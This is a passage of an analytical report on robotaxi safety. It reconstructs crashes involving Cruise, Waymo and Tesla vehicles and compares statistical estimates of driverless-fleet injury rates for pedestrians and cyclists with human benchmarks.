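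Forecasting benchmarks measure the distance between a predicted path and the true one, so they would penalise a forecast that the woman would stay in the next lane. But they usually give the forecasting software clean tracks and correct object classes, so they leave out the tracking and classification errors that caused the bad forecast in Tempe.

No perception metric measures the pause or the braking limits. A track test of the complete car, with a dummy pushing a bicycle across a dark road in front of it, might have exposed both.

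### San Francisco, October 2023

The second reconstruction concerns a robotaxi from Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman at the corner of 5th and Market Streets, and the impact threw her in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

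Cruise (2024) released two linked reports on the crash, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Much of the lawyers' report concerns who at Cruise knew what, and when, as Koopman (2024) points out in a separate analysis. The technical findings come from Exponent. Both firms were working for the company, and the public version of Exponent's report has many passages blacked out. These are the main events in its timeline:

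| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk against the signal |
| −2.9 | The Nissan, in the next lane, hits her at 35 km/h; the Cruise car is travelling at 28 km/h |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; the car is 6.55 metres from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts braking, at 31 km/h |
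| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h |
| +1.78 | It comes to a stop, then moves forward again at up to 12 km/h |
| +5.8 | A wheel-speed fault triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | It stops for good |

Until the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car detected her consistently, classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her across the street. It also compared her forecast path and the Nissan's with its own planned path, but it did not consider that the Nissan and the woman might collide. After they did, the Cruise car sped up slightly before it braked.

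Exponent's own calculations cast doubt on its conclusion that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact with the woman. Exponent calculates that the car could have stopped in time if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the car did, which left the software about 2.1 seconds to react. Exponent's argument that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more convincing, since it assumes that people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

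The dragging had different causes. Just before the impact, the lidar could barely detect her because of her position on the ground, according to an excerpt from Exponent's report quoted by The Autopian. The car's collision-detection system used an inaccurate track of her position and classified the crash as a side collision. The software responds to a side collision by pulling over to the outermost lane, but the correct response was an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognize this because of an error in its map of the lane edge, so the car kept driving.

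The sensors briefly detected the woman's legs under the car, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. The car finally stopped because it detected a difference in speed between its left rear wheel and the others. Exponent found that a change in the woman's classification just before this made no difference, because the software responded the same way to a collision with any object that wasn't a vehicle. In Tempe, by contrast, changes in classification had disrupted the forecast.

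A standard benchmark would have credited the detector for finding the woman until the Nissan hit her, but would have been much less informative about the next few seconds. EuroCity Persons doesn't score people who are lying down, and nuScenes discards boxes without lidar or radar points. Even when a benchmark does score such a person, it may tolerate position errors that matter here. A detection that is off by 1 metre counts as a hit under two of the four nuScenes distance limits, but next to a car less than 2 metres wide, that error could make a frontal collision look like a side collision. The published report doesn't give the actual position error.

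Cruise recalled the software of 950 cars on November 7, 2023. According to NHTSA, the company said a car could try to pull over when it should not, after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. The recall therefore addressed the car's behavior after a collision, not its general ability to detect pedestrians.

The aftermath also shows that outsiders depend heavily on the company for such facts. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3, according to Quinn Emanuel. Cruise played or tried to play the regulators a video of the dragging but did not tell them about it, and a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. The lawyers found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead, but they interviewed only people from Cruise's side. California suspended Cruise's driverless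 permit three weeks after the company met regulators.

### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi without passengers hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her with its front right corner.

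Waymo says that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the stopped vehicle, and that the car then braked hard (Good Morning America, 2026). It also claims that an attentive human driver would have hit her at a higher speed, about 14 mph (Wessling, 2026, *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child*). Outsiders can't easily check that estimate, which depends on how quickly the hypothetical driver reacts. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't state when the car first detected the girl.

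If Waymo's account is right, the remaining question is whether the car should have been driving more slowly. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and firm braking, a car needs about 6.4 metres to stop from 17 mph and 2.8 metres from 10 mph. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended only 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. NHTSA (2026) opened its own evaluation to examine whether the car drove cautiously enough near a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to the posted limits. It will also examine what the car did after the impact.

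Neither agency has published a finding on the cause. A benchmark would help little with the question NHTSA is asking, because no person was visible to label before the girl appeared, although the queue of cars outside a school was reason enough to expect one.

### School buses

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be about to cross the road. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off, according to NHTSA, which opened an investigation the next month. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) notes that officials in Texas reported at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and December. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars that December.

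A later case shows that assuming a perception fault can be misleading. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading students on January 12, 2026. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers passed the same bus, and nobody was hurt.

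The car had evidently detected the bus and responded correctly at first. Its query to the remote worker suggests that the software had low confidence about the bus or its signals, but the worker made the immediate error. A benchmark that gives full credit for a box labelled "bus" doesn't test whether the detector recognises an extended stop arm or whether a remote worker answers correctly.

The NTSB is still investigating the Austin incidents, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the agency has added one from March 25. Final reports usually take 12 to 24 months, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, so the NTSB may not give an official cause before 2027 or 2028.

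In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its earlier investigation with a review, covering 2,895 cars, of whether Waymo's recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the software update. The defect could make a car pass a bus after slowing or stopping for it, which again suggests the problem was not simply a failure to detect the bus. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), on the website Bot Mutiny. The review has not reached a conclusion.

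Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026 over two other problems (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was that the cars did not always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. A car can make this mistake even when it detects the officer perfectly.

### Tesla and cyclist cases

NHTSA's recent Tesla investigations cover a wider range of behaviour. In October 2025 the agency began examining 2.88 million cars with "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance system that requires supervision, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). An investigation opened a year earlier is more relevant to perception because it concerns four crashes in poor visibility.

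On October 9, 2026, NHTSA (2026) began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner provides three video links as evidence. The agency lists no crashes or injuries and has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, the cause could be a sign the car didn't read, an outdated map or a deliberate choice of speed.

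Very few detailed investigations involve cyclists. The NTSB's list, *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, last updated in April 2026, contains two completed cases and two open ones, none involving someone riding a bicycle. The public evidence on cyclists is largely short crash reports written by the companies themselves.

The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's account of a crash in Miami Beach in July 2026 that put a cyclist in hospital with serious injuries. According to Waymo, a human driver making a U-turn hit the cyclist, and the bicycle slid into the front of a Waymo car that had already stopped. If this is accurate, the crash is not evidence of a fault in the Waymo car's perception, although it is recorded as a serious crash between a robotaxi and a cyclist.

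### From single cases to general claims

Case reports are most useful for finding failure mechanisms that benchmarks leave out. Few designers of detection benchmarks would have thought to test whether a system discards a pedestrian's tracking history when it changes the pedestrian's label, or whether a car can detect a person underneath it. Once investigators have described such a mechanism, engineers can test for it, for example by searching recordings for people whose label keeps changing, or by placing a dummy on the ground against a stationary car's bumper and checking that the car doesn't move off.

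Crash investigations can't show how often a mechanism occurs. Uber's software may have switched pedestrians between classes on every trip, nearly always without harm, but the NTSB's reconstruction covers one trip that ended in a death. Agencies also choose which cases to investigate. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of crashes involving Teslas and driver assistance since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). That number depends on how many Teslas are on the road and which crashes attract attention, as well as on how safe the cars are.

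Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles. One injury is too few to estimate a rate precisely, even when the distance driven is known. A single injury in 5 million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 900,000 miles to one every 200 million.

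## Injury crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo has driven far enough without human drivers for researchers to compare injury rates. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles, according to Waymo's public safety data: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

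| Injury crashes involving | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| Anyone | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals are rough estimates calculated from Waymo's crash counts. They account for chance variation but not for errors in the human benchmark, which are the larger worry.

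Waymo's researchers have published two peer-reviewed studies with similar results. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles up to October 2023. It reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo, based on only about three crashes, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. With the additional data, the reductions in injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists were each statistically significant, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

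### Making the crash counts comparable

The data on Waymo crashes come from reports filed under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which since 2021 has required companies to report certain crashes involving driverless systems or advanced driver assistance. For most of that time, driverless companies had to report even slight physical contact. Human drivers often don't report crashes. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes and about 60% of crashes with only property damage are not reported to police.

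Waymo deals with this by counting only the more serious crashes, such as those with an injury or an inflated airbag, and by raising the human injury figures to include unreported crashes. If police records contain 68% of injury crashes, the true number is 1.47 times the recorded one. Without this correction, the table would show about 63 expected pedestrian crashes and 44 expected cyclist crashes, and the reductions would be smaller but still large, at 89% and 80%. The correction is a national average for all injury crashes, and pedestrian crashes in San Francisco may go unreported more or less often.

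The benchmark also has to match where the cars drive. Waymo uses crash and mileage records from the counties it serves, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. This could matter for pedestrians. Waymo (2023) reported that its cars in San Francisco encountered 65% fewer pedestrians and 85% fewer cyclists late at night. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, they meet fewer pedestrians per mile, but each one is harder to see.

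Both sides of the comparison count crashes regardless of fault. One example is the July 2026 crash in Miami Beach, in which another car hit a cyclist and the bicycle then struck a stationary Waymo. According to Waymo's Standing General Order report to NHTSA, reproduced by The Machine Record, the Waymo had been yielding to a pedestrian and stopped when the other car pulled out.

The crash isn't in the table because it happened after June and outside the five cities. Under Waymo's rules it would count as an injury crash, since the bicycle touched the car and the rules use the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence. It would not count if the bicycle had stopped a metre short of the car. Nor would a crash in which a robotaxi made a cyclist swerve and fall without hitting her. Police records have the same gap for human drivers, so the comparison is fair, but the count is a poor guide to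 what the car did wrong.

### An analysis from outside the company

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the insurers' research body IIHS, is the main independent study. It covers driverless-system crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. The researchers reduced 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that were not real crashes or that happened off public roads or under manual control.

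Instead of raising the human figures, they lowered the robotaxi ones. They read the description of every remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 crashes, 159 passed this test, including those marked "maybe", and 64 of the 159 involved driverless Waymo cars. The cars had driven about 50 million miles, compared with 222 billion by people in the same urban areas. A rate ratio below 1 favours Waymo:

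| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected at human rates | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Cyclists | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Motorcyclists | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 (0.06 to 2.81) |
| All types | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, which strongly supports the company's general claim. The study included too few crashes with pedestrians and cyclists to draw a conclusion either way for those groups. For cyclists, the result is consistent with anything from a rate 62% lower than that of human drivers to one more than three times as high.

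The two analyses also use different benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure for human drivers is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Geography probably explains most of the rest, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's is weighted towards the dense districts where its cars drive.

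At the IIHS human rates, people driving Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have had about 23 crashes with pedestrians and 14 with cyclists. Waymo's 7 injury crashes with pedestrians would be 69% fewer and its 9 with cyclists 34% fewer, and the cyclist result would no longer be statistically significant. This benchmark is too harsh on Waymo, since few people walk or cycle in much of suburban Phoenix and Los Angeles. But the pedestrian result holds even against it, so the evidence that Waymo has fewer injury crashes is stronger for pedestrians than for cyclists.

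Driverless cars often travel with nobody inside, which lowers their overall injury figures because fewer people can be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless crashes from all companies with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. Empty cars should have little effect on the pedestrian and cyclist results, because the person at risk is outside the car.

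None of this work is fully independent of the companies, because Waymo supplies the mileage and the operators write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions and found that its classifications tended to reflect the operator's point of view. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the descriptions.

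### Other operators

No company other than Waymo has published enough mileage data to calculate a comparable rate. Companies must report crashes but not miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues counted 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Some of these crashes happened while a human was supervising. The counts can't show which company was safer without the number of miles each drove.

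Cruise had 41 such crashes in driverless operation. If the 5 million miles it mentioned after the San Francisco crash were all driverless, its rate was very roughly 8 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.28 for Waymo. Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco, where crashes are more frequent, and its true mileage was somewhat higher. But the gap is too large to assume that one robotaxi company's record applies to another.

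Industry-wide totals are even less useful. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 and describes the trend as increasing. Waymo, the largest fleet, accounts for about two thirds of the reports. Its driverless mileage rose from about 40 million in 2024 to roughly 120 million in 2025, faster than the incident total. NHTSA also raised the reporting threshold in June 2025. In a presentation describing 1,493 driverless-system crashes, Espeland (2026), of NHTSA, states that it makes no safety claims.

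### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

A fleet that has driven N miles without killing a pedestrian could still have a true death rate well above zero. If the rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in N miles is e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 ÷ N.

If none of Waymo's 271.3 million miles had ended in a pedestrian's death, the upper bound on its pedestrian death rate would be one per 90 million miles. The human rate in the United States is about one per 510 million, so Waymo's rate could still be more than five times as high. A fleet would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that its rate was below the national one, and almost 9 billion without a cyclist death to show the same for cyclists. Waymo added roughly 16 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that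 pace it would reach 1.5 billion in about six and a half years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

The national rate is not an ideal comparison either, since it includes freeways and country roads. Teoh and colleagues give a closer comparison for deaths of all kinds. Human-driven vehicles in the study areas had 4,895 fatal crash involvements, or one per 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but a human-driven fleet crashing at the average rate would also have had none over that distance about a third of the time.

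A single death, whoever caused it, raises the upper bound from 3 ÷ N to 4.7 ÷ N, and the distance needed to show a rate below the national one from 1.5 to 2.4 billion miles. One such death occurred in August 2026, when an SUV hit a pedestrian in Dallas and threw him into a Waymo car (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*). The Waymo was in the opposite lane, according to CBS News (2026, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*).

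Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it has not driven enough miles to test one statistically. It combines deaths with serious injuries, and on that measure it had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. These figures cover everyone involved, including people in other cars, and leave out crashes for which Waymo has not yet obtained the police report.

### Why a fleet can do well when public detectors miss people

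Seven injury crashes in 271.3 million miles is about one per 39 million miles. If the cars passed only one pedestrian per mile, they injured about one in every 39 million pedestrians they passed. By comparison, even the best public detectors miss several per cent of labelled people, and a much larger share of those who are far away or behind obstacles.

Both can be true partly because a benchmark scores every frame, while a car only has to detect each person in time. At 40 km/h, a car that first has a view of a pedestrian 40 metres ahead has about 2.8 seconds before it must brake firmly. With ten lidar readings a second, its detector gets about 28 chances, each from closer than the last. These chances aren't independent, but a tracker can bridge short gaps in detection. Also, most of the people a detector misses never come near the car's path.

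A robotaxi has other advantages over a published detector. Its cameras, lidar and radar overlap, so one sensor may pick up a person whom another misses. Its maker can train the software on private recordings from the streets where the robotaxi drives. It drives only in areas the company has chosen and mapped. The map shows where the crossings and kerbs are, so the software can treat an unfamiliar shape in the road as a possible hazard.

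Cautious driving probably helps too, because a car that slows down in uncertain situations can avoid hitting somebody even if its detector finds them late. Jang found that driverless cars were often stationary at the moment of impact. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of the driverless cars had stopped, compared with 6% of human-driven vehicles in the same position. When two vehicles crossed paths at a junction, the figures were 20% and 0.4%.

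The human benchmark is also easier to beat because it includes people who were drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues note that a fleet that beats it drives better than people actually do, but not necessarily as well as a person could. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these factors contributes to Waymo's record.

### Why a low crash rate says little about perception

Two fleets could have the same pedestrian injury rate with very different detectors. One might detect people early and drive at the speed limit, while the other detects them late and makes up for it by driving slowly. The rate also leaves out every near miss in which a pedestrian jumped back or another driver braked.

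A crash does not always mean that perception failed. Among the 159 crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged worth reporting, 20 involved a pedestrian, cyclist, e-scooter rider or motorcyclist. The automated vehicle struck the other party in only three of these 20, but they considered the vehicle a likely or possible main contributor in six, including three of the five cyclist crashes. Five crashes are too few for a firm conclusion, but they show why being hit by the other party doesn't establish that the car behaved well.

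### Other cities, software versions and road users

Waymo's percentage reductions in injury crashes vary between cities mainly because human crash rates vary. Its injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. A similar fleet in a city with much safer human drivers might show little advantage. None of the five cities has much snow, so the results provide almost no evidence about winter driving.

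The totals also combine every software version Waymo has used. This is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, and more than 80% of the miles date from 2025 or later. But a bad update would be slow to show up in them. At Waymo's average rate, 20 million miles should produce about 0.5 injury crashes with pedestrians. If a new version tripled the risk, there would still be a 21% chance of no such crashes over that distance.

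A fleet with a good crash record can also have a known defect. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Such a defect endangers road workers on foot, among others. Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it would not include a worker hit on a freeway.

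Crash data for rare groups of road users are as sparse as the public datasets. Teoh and colleagues excluded riders of e-scooters and similar devices from their rate comparison because police records don't identify them. Waymo's crash types don't separate out children or wheelchair users. If wheelchair users made up 1% of pedestrian injury crashes, human drivers would have injured about one over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet that hit none over that distance could be much safer for them than human drivers, or several times more dangerous.
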